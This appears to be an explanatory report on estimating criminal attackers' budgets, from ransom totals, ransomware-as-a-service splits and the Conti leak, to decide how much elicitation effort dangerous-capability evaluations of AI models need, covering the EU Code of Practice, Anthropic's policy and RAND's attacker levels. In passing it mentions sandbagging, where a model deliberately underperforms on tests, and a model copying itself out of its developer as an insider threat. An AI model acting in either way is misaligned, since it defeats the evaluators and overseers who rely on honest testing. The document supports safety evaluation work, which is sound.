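# Estimating attackers' budgets from criminal markets to decide how hard to test AI models

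## Why an evaluation needs an estimate of the attacker's budget

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before and after they release a model, and government institutes and independent testers run them too. Most consist of tasks with a checkable outcome. In a cyber evaluation, the evaluator might build a practice network, tell the model to break in, and check whether it retrieves a particular file. If the model fails, the developer may release it with ordinary safeguards, but if it succeeds, the developer may add filters, restrict access to vetted customers, or hold the model back.

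An evaluation's result depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the European Union's voluntary rulebook for developers, defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The definition doesn't specify by whom. A well-funded laboratory, a ransomware gang and a lone teenager would each get something different out of the same model, so an evaluator has to decide which of them the test should represent.

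Elicitation methods differ greatly in how much time and money they take. Prompting, which means finding the instructions that get the best work from the model, may take an afternoon. A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task, can take engineers weeks. The choice of tools also affects the results, since a model that can run a network scanner and read the output will hack better than one that can only describe the commands. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on chosen examples, either to improve a skill or to make it stop refusing harmful requests. An evaluator can also spend more on running the model. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a higher token budget lets the model read and write more text during one attempt. The evaluator can also pay for many attempts at the same task.

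Evaluators sometimes leave out even cheap techniques. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its first year of testing under its own safety policy and reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers). Anthropic thought there was a low risk of substantial under-elicitation, where the measured ability is well below the real one. Readers who saw only the scores could not have known that the techniques were missing.

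### A failure at $2 and a failure at $10,000

If an evaluator reports that a model could not break into the practice network, what that result means depends heavily on whether the model had $2 or $10,000 worth of tokens to work with.

If each attempt costs $2 and independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a single attempt fails 99.9% of the time, so its failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability. An evaluator who spends $10,000 gets 5,000 attempts, and the chance that they all fail is about 0.7%. After 5,000 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.06%, which means that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than about $3,300 per success on average. After one failure, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about $2.10.

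Real failures are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge will lack it on all 5,000 tries. The calculation also covers only repetition, and an attacker might do better with one long attempt or a better scaffold than with thousands of short attempts. A larger budget can pay for those improvements too, and they change *p*, so the $2 test probably shows even less than the calculation implies. In hacking, attackers can also usually tell when a break-in has worked, so they can discard the failures and keep the one success.

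An estimate of the attacker's budget gives the evaluator a reason to stop spending at a particular figure, and gives others a specific assumption to dispute. There is some case for ignoring the attacker and spending as much as possible when the harm would be grave and tokens are cheap, but that rule sets no limit. A test at $10,000 doesn't show what the model could do with $1 million, and even $10,000 on each of 300 tasks comes to $3 million for every model. Heavy spending also produces successes that are hard to interpret. If a model gets into a network after $50,000 of tokens, and the criminals who might want that network would give up at $1,000, the developer has found a real ability but has not shown that those criminals could use it. A state intelligence service with more patience might be able to.

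### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules already loosely tie the effort put into an evaluation to the attacker. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply, though they may choose another. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on evaluations.

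In Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, signatories commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation, using techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The appendix lists changing the amount of computing the model uses while it answers, the rate limits, the scaffolding and the tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, signatories will "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario and match the expected conditions of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding.

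A company's engineers may well be better at elicitation than any criminal gang, but the first promise still doesn't make the second redundant, because a company with the best scaffold can stop after spending $2 a task. It is also unclear what matching an attacker's "capabilities" covers. The word could mean skill alone or skill and money, and the money could be all the attacker has or only what the attacker would sensibly spend on this kind of attack. Those amounts could be far apart for a rich gang with many possible victims. Signatories also write the risk scenarios themselves, so a company with a model to sell makes the first decision about which misuse actors are relevant.

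Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have adequate staff, engineering support and compute, including enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The engineers' work includes checking the results for software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The team has to design, debug, run and analyse the tests in that time, whereas a criminal group can keep using a released model for as long as it stays available.

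Under Appendix 3.4, the adequacy of a budget depends on the needs of the evaluation, and under Appendix 3.2, elicitation depends on the attacker, but the Code gives no figure or formula connecting the two. It does specify a budget for one attacker, a group with up to EUR 1 million for a single operation. But it uses that group to set the standard for protecting models from theft, and does not use the figure in its provisions on elicitation.

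Under Measure 4.1, signatories add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin must account for possible under-elicitation. Under Measure 7.3, they tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how they elicited the model and what access and other resources their evaluators had. The office should therefore be able to learn whether a negative result came after $2 or $10,000 of testing. The public may not, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

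These duties carried little legal threat in their first year. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme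 cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Staffing limits what those powers can achieve. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size will probably repeat few expensive tests and will have to rely mostly on what companies report. To judge whether a company spent enough on testing, the unit's staff need some idea of what an attacker would spend.

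### How Anthropic's policy changed

Companies have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic's are a useful case because the company has changed its approach to elicitation more than once, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its first version, from September 2023, set elicitation at 1% of compute and included a sixfold buffer between the model being tested and the level of ability that would cause concern.

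A rule of that kind is easy to check, but it scales with the developer's own computing regardless of what an attacker could afford. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It explained that specific methods go out of date as research moves on, and that the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise buffer. It replaced the 1% rule with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries.

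Evaluators most often need to interpret the requirement in the form it had by May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to demonstrate that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Researchers were to assume that attackers might steal the model or use a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its safeguards), and so to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They were to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add, and at a minimum to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. A footnote gave some idea of the attacker, a "moderately resourced group" that did not build large amounts of custom infrastructure or rely on confidential information.

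The word "extrapolate" in that clause means that Anthropic promised to spend enough to project what would happen at the attacker's level of spending, rather than to match it. This is reasonable when matching it is out of reach. An evaluator who has measured success at $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt can draw a capability curve through the results and extend it. But whether to extend it to $5,000 or to $5 million depends on the attacker, and "moderately resourced" is too vague to settle which.

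The clause also covered less than its wording suggests. It applied only to the policy's formal capability thresholds, which in 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic listed cyber operations separately, as an ability that needed investigation but had no threshold yet. The clause therefore did not call for evidence about attackers' money in cyber operations, the domain where that evidence is best.

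Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the elicitation clause, which is still absent from version 3.4, in effect since July. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its threat models, evaluations and their results, safeguards, and reasoning about the remaining risk. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and it is working towards regular public review of the reports by outsiders. Anthropic says it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers the looser approach of making an argument and exposing it to criticism.

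Version 3.4 still describes the attacker's resources, but now in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on what a well-resourced team could accomplish with the model. A footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. Anthropic adds that it means teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. This is more concrete than anything in version 2.2, but it defines the threshold without specifying how hard to test. It should still affect the testing. If the concern is what a team with millions could do, a failed test that cost a few thousand dollars cannot settle the matter without an argument about what the rest of the money would buy.

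It is hard to say whether the rewrite weakened the commitment. Anthropic gave up an explicit promise about elicitation and took on a duty to publish its reasoning. The published reasoning may be more useful than the promise if it includes the calculations behind each test, but the policy does not require Anthropic to include them. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic must still report its elicitation to the AI Office, and its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence and how it evaluates capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, counts seven companies whose policies address elicitation, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

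### From the attacker to the error range

None of these provisions includes a method for estimating the attacker's resources. Two companies could each announce in good faith that they had matched a realistic criminal group, one after spending $50 per attempt and the other after spending $50,000, and a regulator would have no agreed way to decide which was right. The Code leaves room for such a method under Measure 3.1, which has signatories gather information that is not tied to any particular model and use it in designing their evaluations. Their sources can include open-source intelligence, incident databases and expert interviews. Ransom payments, leaked accounts from criminal groups, and the prices of stolen access and software exploits would all qualify. Most of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, because criminals trade often enough in that area to produce a record of prices.

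The evaluator first chooses which attacker to consider, since a lone fraudster, a ransomware group and an intelligence service differ in staff and time as well as in money. RAND, an American research organisation, has sorted attackers into five tiers on roughly those lines. The evaluator then estimates the chosen attacker's budget, separating what the attacker owns from what it would put into this kind of attack. The budget is the most the attacker could spend, but many attackers would stop well below it, once another dollar of tokens or labour no longer brings in a dollar of expected gain. The evaluator can then write a test plan that sets the token budget, the number of attempts, and the work on scaffolds and fine-tuning. Finally, the evaluator adds an error range to the estimate, because a gang's income pieced together from ransom payments could be wrong by a large factor, and a test plan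 based on it would be wrong by as much.

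## Choosing the attacker and the kind of budget

The evaluator should choose the type of attacker before looking for figures. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, leaves a much better financial record than espionage or sabotage. An evaluator who starts from the available data will probably end up testing for ransomware, even if the developer was worried about a different harm.

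The attacker also has to be defined more narrowly than "criminals". In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) specify an actor, a target and a vector (the sequence of steps that leads to harm) for each scenario they model. Their nine scenarios range from an amateur who tricks companies with fraudulent emails to a state service that steals secrets. They favoured attacks with a long record, dropped unrealistic ones, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

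Murray and colleagues exclude attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. That has largely been true so far, but dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to find models that would change it. There is a good case for keeping hobbyists on the list of attackers and recording what they have before they get access to the model.

### RAND's five levels

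Murray and colleagues describe their actors using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts cyber operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.) Each level is defined by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Money for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
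|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target; insiders have far less money and skill but significant access |
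| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state help |

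The sums are ceilings, which rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. On money alone, an attack that costs $20,000 exceeds the OC2 ceiling and counts as OC3, as does one that costs $1 million. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum. If an evaluator writes only "OC3" in a test plan, readers could assume budgets that differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

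OC3 is also the most mixed level. It includes well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees, and RAND groups them because defending against them takes a similar investment. That grouping makes sense for a security team, but an evaluator can't use the $1 million ceiling to estimate the budget of a disgruntled employee, who may have none.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how used to build models. It reproduces the scale's five definitions unchanged, including the dollar amounts.

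The levels classify operations, though people often use them for attackers. RAND lists capable hacker groups under OC2 when they run untargeted or low-priority attacks, so the same gang can appear at two levels depending on the attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and define an OC3 actor as one that would perform operations up to OC3. This definition is convenient, but it makes it easy to mistake the budget for one operation for the group's total funds.

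### From theft to misuse

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) describes almost the same attacker as OC3, but without insiders and with the budget in euros instead of dollars. It defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by non-state actors, roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure but no access to the target. The Code defines insiders separately and includes a model that copies itself out of the company in that definition. It gives no source for the sum, but the figure presumably comes from RAND's report, which has very similar wording and which the Code names elsewhere as relevant security guidance.

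Both definitions were written to set the level of security against model theft. RAND explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access to a model, and the Code doesn't define the "misuse actors" whose elicitation companies promise to match. An evaluator who uses the EUR 1 million figure as the budget for a misuse test is therefore assuming something that neither document supports.

Some of RAND's description of attackers carries over from weight theft to misuse. Its categories classify offensive cyber operations by their resources, and Murray and colleagues could apply them unchanged to phishing, ransomware and sabotage. The budgets are harder to carry over because the number of targets differs. A thief who wants a model's weights attacks one company and may sensibly spend their whole budget on it, but someone who misuses a model can aim it at hundreds of victims and would be foolish to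 spend $1 million on most of them.

The kind of access that matters also differs. RAND's definitions cover access to the AI company, but someone misusing a model can open an account or download the model, and the hard part is getting access to the victim's network. A security team also has to plan for the most resources an attacker could use, whereas ordinary criminals misusing a model would probably use far fewer.

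### Where the sums come from

RAND developed the levels "in consultation with experts" and interviewed 32 people for the whole report, including government security staff, security specialists from industry and senior staff at AI companies. RAND describes a fairly careful procedure for judging which attack methods are feasible at each level. Experts gave scores, commented on the tentative averages and argued in workshops, and RAND disregarded claims that real cases contradicted. The chapter that defines the levels describes no comparable procedure for estimating the budgets. It cites no attacks with known costs and no market prices, and it doesn't report how much the experts' figures differed. RAND quotes some public figures on state programmes, but those are mostly national totals.

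The 2026 report adds little on this point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate how feasible attack methods were at each level, which largely takes the levels as given. In the 2024 work, experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do. This is some reason to trust the lower levels more, though the experts were agreeing about abilities, not budgets.

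Dividing the money by the labour gives a rough check. If "several months" means six, ten people at OC3 work five person-years, and $1 million comes to $200,000 per person-year. At OC4, 100 people work for a year on $10 million, which comes to $100,000 per person-year. An OC4 operation could have very little left for computing if the budget has to cover wages, but could spend the whole $10 million on tokens if wages are paid separately. That difference matters a great deal for an AI evaluation. RAND's phrase "total budget" suggests that wages are included, but the definitions don't make this clear.

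*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, identifies another gap. RAND defines the attacker in numbers but requires only that a secure system can "likely" thwart the attack, without giving a probability. A misuse test has the same problem, because a budget doesn't specify how often the attack must succeed within it.

The sums are best read as informed order-of-magnitude guesses. They help people agree on roughly which attacker they are discussing but are too rough to set a token budget.

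### Which budget?

Even with good financial data, two evaluators can study the same group and report very different budgets, because "budget" can mean several things. Annual revenue is what the group takes in. Annual spending is what remains after the members have taken their profits. The operation budget is what the group can spend on one attack against one target, and the development budget is what it can spend once on tools or methods that it reuses against many targets. Only part of the operation or development budget will go to AI, since the group must also pay for people, servers and stolen logins.

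Suppose a ransomware group takes in $5 million a year and attacks 40 companies. The members keep half. They spend $500,000 of the rest on malware and tools they use in every attack, and $2 million on the attacks themselves. A tenth of each of these two spending amounts goes to AI.

| What "budget" means | How to get it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | All ransoms received | $5,000,000 |
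| Annual spending | Revenue minus members' profits | $2,500,000 |
| Development budget | Spending on reusable tools | $500,000 |
| Operation budget | $2,000,000 ÷ 40 attacks | $50,000 |
| AI part of the development budget | One tenth of $500,000 | $50,000 |
| AI part of the operation budget | One tenth of $50,000 | $5,000 |

The group's revenue is 100 times its operation budget and 1,000 times what it spends on AI in one attack. Giving the model $5 million of tokens to break into one practice network would simulate an attacker that doesn't exist. But giving a bare model $5,000 of tokens would leave out whatever the group had built with its $50,000 of AI development money.

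That second mistake is easy to make because the two budgets pay for different parts of elicitation. The group pays a development cost once, for a scaffold or a fine-tuned model, and an operation cost for the tokens in each attempt. Spreading the $50,000 over 40 attacks gives $1,250 each. Adding that to the token budget, for a total of $6,250, understates the attacker's resources, because every attack uses the whole $50,000 tool.

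RAND makes a related point about states, which can reuse a capability they already own for much less than it would cost to buy or develop from scratch. The from-scratch price is a common way to judge how hard an attack is. For example, a flaw giving control of the Chrome browser might be priced at $500,000. RAND's budgets are for individual operations and leave out most of the earlier investment in such capabilities. An OC3 group has $1 million plus "major" infrastructure paid for before the operation began. The number of operations matters too. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which at $10 million apiece would come to over $1 billion.

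The budget for one operation is easily confused with a group's total resources. Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small firms features a group of about ten people "with resources of ~$1m", which turns RAND's ceiling for one operation into the group's total. In this case, $1 million is much more plausible as the total. Their baseline estimates, which assume no useful help from AI, give the group a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of moving through the network, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of being paid. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that an attempt ends in a payment. If the group spent $1 million on every attempt, it would need ransoms of about $30 million to break even, from firms whose annual revenue is only $10 million to $50 million.

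An evaluator should therefore write down what each figure measures when adding it to the estimate. Ransom payments indicate revenue, and estimating the other amounts from revenue requires records of spending, such as the leaked accounts of the ransomware group Conti.

### People, time and access

Money is the easiest resource to compare across attackers, but a lack of money may not be what holds a particular attacker back. Murray and colleagues prompted language models to play cybersecurity experts and asked how many more groups would take up ransomware if AI improved. The simulated experts disagreed mainly about what keeps groups out now. They cited a lack of technical skill, which a model could supply, as well as a lack of organisation, money, criminal contacts and tolerance for risk, where a model would help less.

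Simulated experts are weak evidence about real criminals, but the nine human experts in the same project raised similar issues. Some argued that an established OC3 group must already be skilled, so AI would mostly help weaker groups. They also discussed whether groups would want to launch many more attacks, given the risk of drawing attention. They noted that the top eight initial access brokers, criminals who sell entry to networks they have already broken into, account for 80% of all listings. Ransomware operators buy that entry and hand the better-defended targets to their better partners. For a group like this, another $10,000 of tokens may matter less than a good supplier of access or an additional skilled partner.

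Time can also limit an attacker. Someone with a stolen password can use it only until the victim changes it, and money can't extend that. Running 50 copies of a model at once helps with searching code for flaws, but it helps much less when the next step depends on an employee opening an email. A government agency that can wait a year has options that a gang with a week doesn't, even if both spend the same amount.

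The right test depends on the attacker's access. An insider with no budget starts inside the network, so a test that makes the model break in from outside is weak evidence of what that person could do with the model. The same applies to a group that buys access to the network. At OC5, the scarce resource may be expertise that isn't public, which an evaluator can't reproduce by buying more tokens.

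AI complicates the record because attackers can pay for a model to do work that would otherwise need people. RAND describes an OC3 operation as comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals. If a model can do most of that work, one person with $10,000 may be able to run an OC3 operation. The evaluator should therefore record only the people the attacker has without the model. The test measures what the model adds, so including the model's help in the headcount would count it twice.

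With some further assumptions about its staff, a usable entry for the invented ransomware group might list ten experienced people, about a week per attack, network access bought from a broker, and a budget of $50,000 per attack plus $500,000 a year for shared tools. A tenth of each amount would be available for AI. Another evaluator could dispute any one of these figures and still keep the rest.

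## Estimating a criminal group's budget from ransoms and leaked accounts

Outsiders almost never see a ransomware group's accounts, so an evaluator usually has to start with the total ransoms paid in a year. The evaluator then estimates one group's share, divides it between the people who built the malware and the people who carried out the attacks, and estimates how much they spent and how much they kept. Leaks from inside a few groups help with the later steps, and the Conti leak of 2022 is the most useful.

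### The market total

The best-known total for ransom payments comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts them at about $820 million for 2025, down 8% from $892 million for 2024.

Tracing works because most victims pay in Bitcoin. Bitcoin's public ledger records the amount of every transfer and the addresses that sent and received it, but not who owns them, so an analyst must first identify addresses that belong to criminals. According to SANS Institute, Chainalysis gets these from ransom notes, dark web posts, and disclosures by firms that help victims respond to attacks. From one known address, the analyst can follow the money to a wallet where the group pools its income, then work backwards from that wallet to payments by other victims.

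Published ransom totals rise as investigators find new addresses, since an address discovered in 2026 may have received ransoms in 2024. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it by about 10% over the following year. It expects further tracing to bring the 2025 total close to or above $900 million. The payments that remain hidden could add up to much more than these revisions. Coverage also varies by group. Stoik's *Following one ransom, properly* points out that Ransomwhere, a volunteer-run public database of ransom payments, has no entries for Qilin, one of the busiest groups. Chainalysis has far better data, but it must also know some groups' wallets better than others.

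A second count comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other companies. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The 2024 figure is 18% below Chainalysis's revised one. They are this close partly by luck, because the errors in FinCEN's count partly cancel. It misses payments that never pass through a firm that reports to FinCEN, but it includes attempted payments as well as completed ones, and some reports cover transfers between accounts or legal activity. The same document also gives two totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion in one place and $1.56 billion in another, from almost the same number of reports. All of these annual totals are probably accurate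 to within a few tens of percent at best.

The half-year figures available for 2026 cover claimed attacks, not revenue. Ransomware groups claimed 4,641 attacks between January and June, up 6% from 4,381 a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Bitdefender in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). This rise is weak evidence of higher income, because in 2025 claims rose by 50% while payments fell.

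A leak in October 2026 raised the possibility that the market totals omit a large amount of money. An unidentified person published thousands of internal messages from the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that steals files, mostly from law firms, and demands money to keep them private. In *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms*, Martin (2026) found roughly $200 million in settlements in the gang's own records. In *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, Paganini (2026) put the alleged takings at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months. Nobody has verified the whole sum. Chainalysis tied some cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group but would not confirm the rest.

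If the gang's figures are right, it took in about a quarter as much in half a year as Chainalysis traced for all groups in 2025. Criminals do exaggerate, including to each other. But according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), several of the victims in the chats had paid specifically to keep the incident secret. Tracers would find such payments late or never.

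### A few large payments bring in most of the money

Chainalysis put the median ransom in 2025 at $59,556. The mean must be several times higher, but it can only be estimated roughly. Bitdefender's count for the first half of 2025 suggests 8,000 to 9,000 claimed victims over the full year, and Chainalysis estimated that 28% of ransoms were paid. If 28% of 8,500 claimed victims paid, the mean payment was about $345,000.

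That calculation is flawed because the claims come from leak sites, where groups threaten to publish victims' files and mostly name victims who have not paid. If the 8,500 were all the victims who did not pay, or 72% of the total, then about 3,300 victims who never appeared on a leak site paid an average of $250,000. Neither estimate is likely to be exact, since Chainalysis warns that a victim on a leak site may still have paid, that some claims are false, and that groups repost old victims or copy them from other groups' sites.

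Every source shows the same gap between mean and median, although the amounts differ greatly:

| Source and period | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 (mean estimated as above) | $250,000–$345,000 | $59,556 | 4–6 |
| FinCEN, 2023 (total ÷ incidents) | about $730,000 | $175,000 | 4 |
| FinCEN, 2024 (total ÷ incidents) | about $500,000 | $155,257 | 3 |
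| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 (from its reported changes) | about $1.9 million | about $150,000 | 12 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | 3 |

Sums of money often follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are small and a few are enormous. If payments follow this pattern and their mean is five times their median, the largest tenth of payments bring in about 70% of the money. If the mean is three times the median, they bring in nearly 60%.

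The medians are a poor guide to what a typical victim pays, because each source covers different victims. For 2024, Chainalysis's median was $12,738 and FinCEN's was twelve times as high. Chainalysis can count tiny payments that no bank would report, while Coveware's data covers only victims who hire a specialist firm. Chainalysis's median rose 368% in 2025 while its total hardly changed, possibly because it counted fewer very small payments.

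The main consequence for an evaluator is that a group's income depends on a handful of victims. A group that collects one $10 million ransom may have a very different budget from an equally skilled group that doesn't, and both budgets could change within three months.

### From the market to one group

FinCEN identified 267 ransomware variants in reports covering 2022 to 2024. A variant is a version of the malware, and usually corresponds to one group. The ten variants with the highest payments accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion total, or roughly 70%. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, accounted for $395 million (19%), LockBit for $252 million (12%), and the tenth variant for $70 million (a little over 3%). That leaves about $600 million for the other 257 variants, an average of less than $800,000 a year each. The true average is lower, because some of that money was recorded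 in reports that did not name a variant.

The market may have become less concentrated since then. Police disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit two months later, and Chainalysis cites analyses that track as many as 85 active extortion groups in 2025. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. Arete, another firm that responds to attacks, reports more concentration, with Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom making up over a third of its cases in the first half of 2026. The two firms have different clients and cover different months, so both could be right.

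A group's share of incidents can be a poor estimate of its share of ransom income. In FinCEN's data, Phobos had 202 incidents and took $13 million, while Hive had 77 and took $96 million. An evaluator who assigned income in proportion to incidents would estimate Phobos's revenue at about 2.6 times Hive's, when it was about a seventh.

Some estimates come from tracing one group's payments rather than from the market total. According to The Block's *$34 million in crypto payments traced to Embargo ransomware group*, TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, found that a smaller group called Embargo had processed about $34.2 million since it emerged in April 2024. TRM suspects that Embargo is a new name for ALPHV or a successor to it. This matters because the founders of a renamed or successor group may bring savings, tools and experienced staff, in which case its first year of ransoms would badly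 understate what it could spend.

### Dividing the ransom

Many of these groups run ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the malware and runs the leak site and the payment system. In return for a share of the ransom, affiliates break into networks, steal files, deploy the malware and usually negotiate with victims.

The core usually gets the smaller share of a ransom. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) looked at 17 Conti ransoms that the recipients had immediately divided between two wallets. The core kept between 5% and 40% of each ransom, and 20% in nine cases. LockBit's core also kept 20%, with the rest going to the affiliate, according to TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise*. The Gentlemen, one of the leading groups of 2026, has advertised that affiliates can keep up to 90%, the security company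 Gurucul reports. Competition for affiliates may be pushing the core's share down.

The core's share roughly corresponds to the development budget, and the affiliates' share to the operation budget. An evaluator testing whether a model could help write better ransomware should look at the core's 20%, while one testing whether it could help break into a single company's network should look at an affiliate's budget. Adding the two makes sense only if the core carries out its own attacks.

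Affiliates of the same group can also earn very different amounts. TRM Labs used data leaked from LockBit's control panel in 2025 to estimate that an affiliate called Swan earned $1.6 million, which is 80% of a single $2 million ransom. Another affiliate, Lofikdis, earned $4,827, even though he exchanged more messages with victims. Both had the same malware. Describing an attacker as "a LockBit affiliate" is therefore not precise enough to set a budget, since Swan could have paid for a large amount of computing and Lofikdis could barely have covered a month of it.

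The Black Basta leak is more informative about who controlled the money. According to Communications of the ACM, the person who published the group's chats accused its alleged leader of putting his own profits ahead of the group, and accused some members of collecting ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. The accuser had a grudge, but a leader can keep revenue that would otherwise fund the group's next attack. Black Basta's members may also have moved to another group. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), which analyzes that group's own leaked chats, concludes with moderate to high confidence that The Gentlemen descends from Black Basta.

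### What Conti spent

Outsiders know Conti's finances better than any other group's. It was among the top three ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gray and colleagues worked mainly with 168,624 messages from one chat server with 463 user names.

The researchers searched the messages for Bitcoin addresses and found 666. For each one, they read the ten messages before and after it and labelled what the address was for, such as a salary, a reimbursement or a ransom. To check this labelling, three people separately labelled the addresses in 100 posts. They agreed substantially, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then looked up how much money had passed through each address.

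The chats contained plenty of salary requests but very few ransoms, because Conti dealt with victims on a separate system. Gray and colleagues therefore had to infer most of the income. An address counted as a likely ransom payment if it met three conditions:

- It had sent money, directly or through other addresses, to an address in the leak.
- It had split its money between two wallets in an exact multiple of 5%, as a core group and an affiliate would.
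- More than 99% of its money had come from a low-risk exchange, where a victim would probably buy Bitcoin, or from one large cluster of addresses that had funded many known Conti ransoms.

This produced 75 likely payments worth $83.9 million. The full accounts look like this:

| Item | Amount | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms in the leaked chats | $3.4 million | 5 |
| Ransoms already in the Ransomwhere database | $17.1 million | 28 |
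| Likely ransoms to Conti | $57.4 million | 41 |
| Likely ransoms to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor | $26.5 million | 34 |
| Total income | $104.4 million | 107 |
| Salaries | $21.9 million | 419 |
| Salaries and reimbursements from the same addresses | $5.4 million | 15 |
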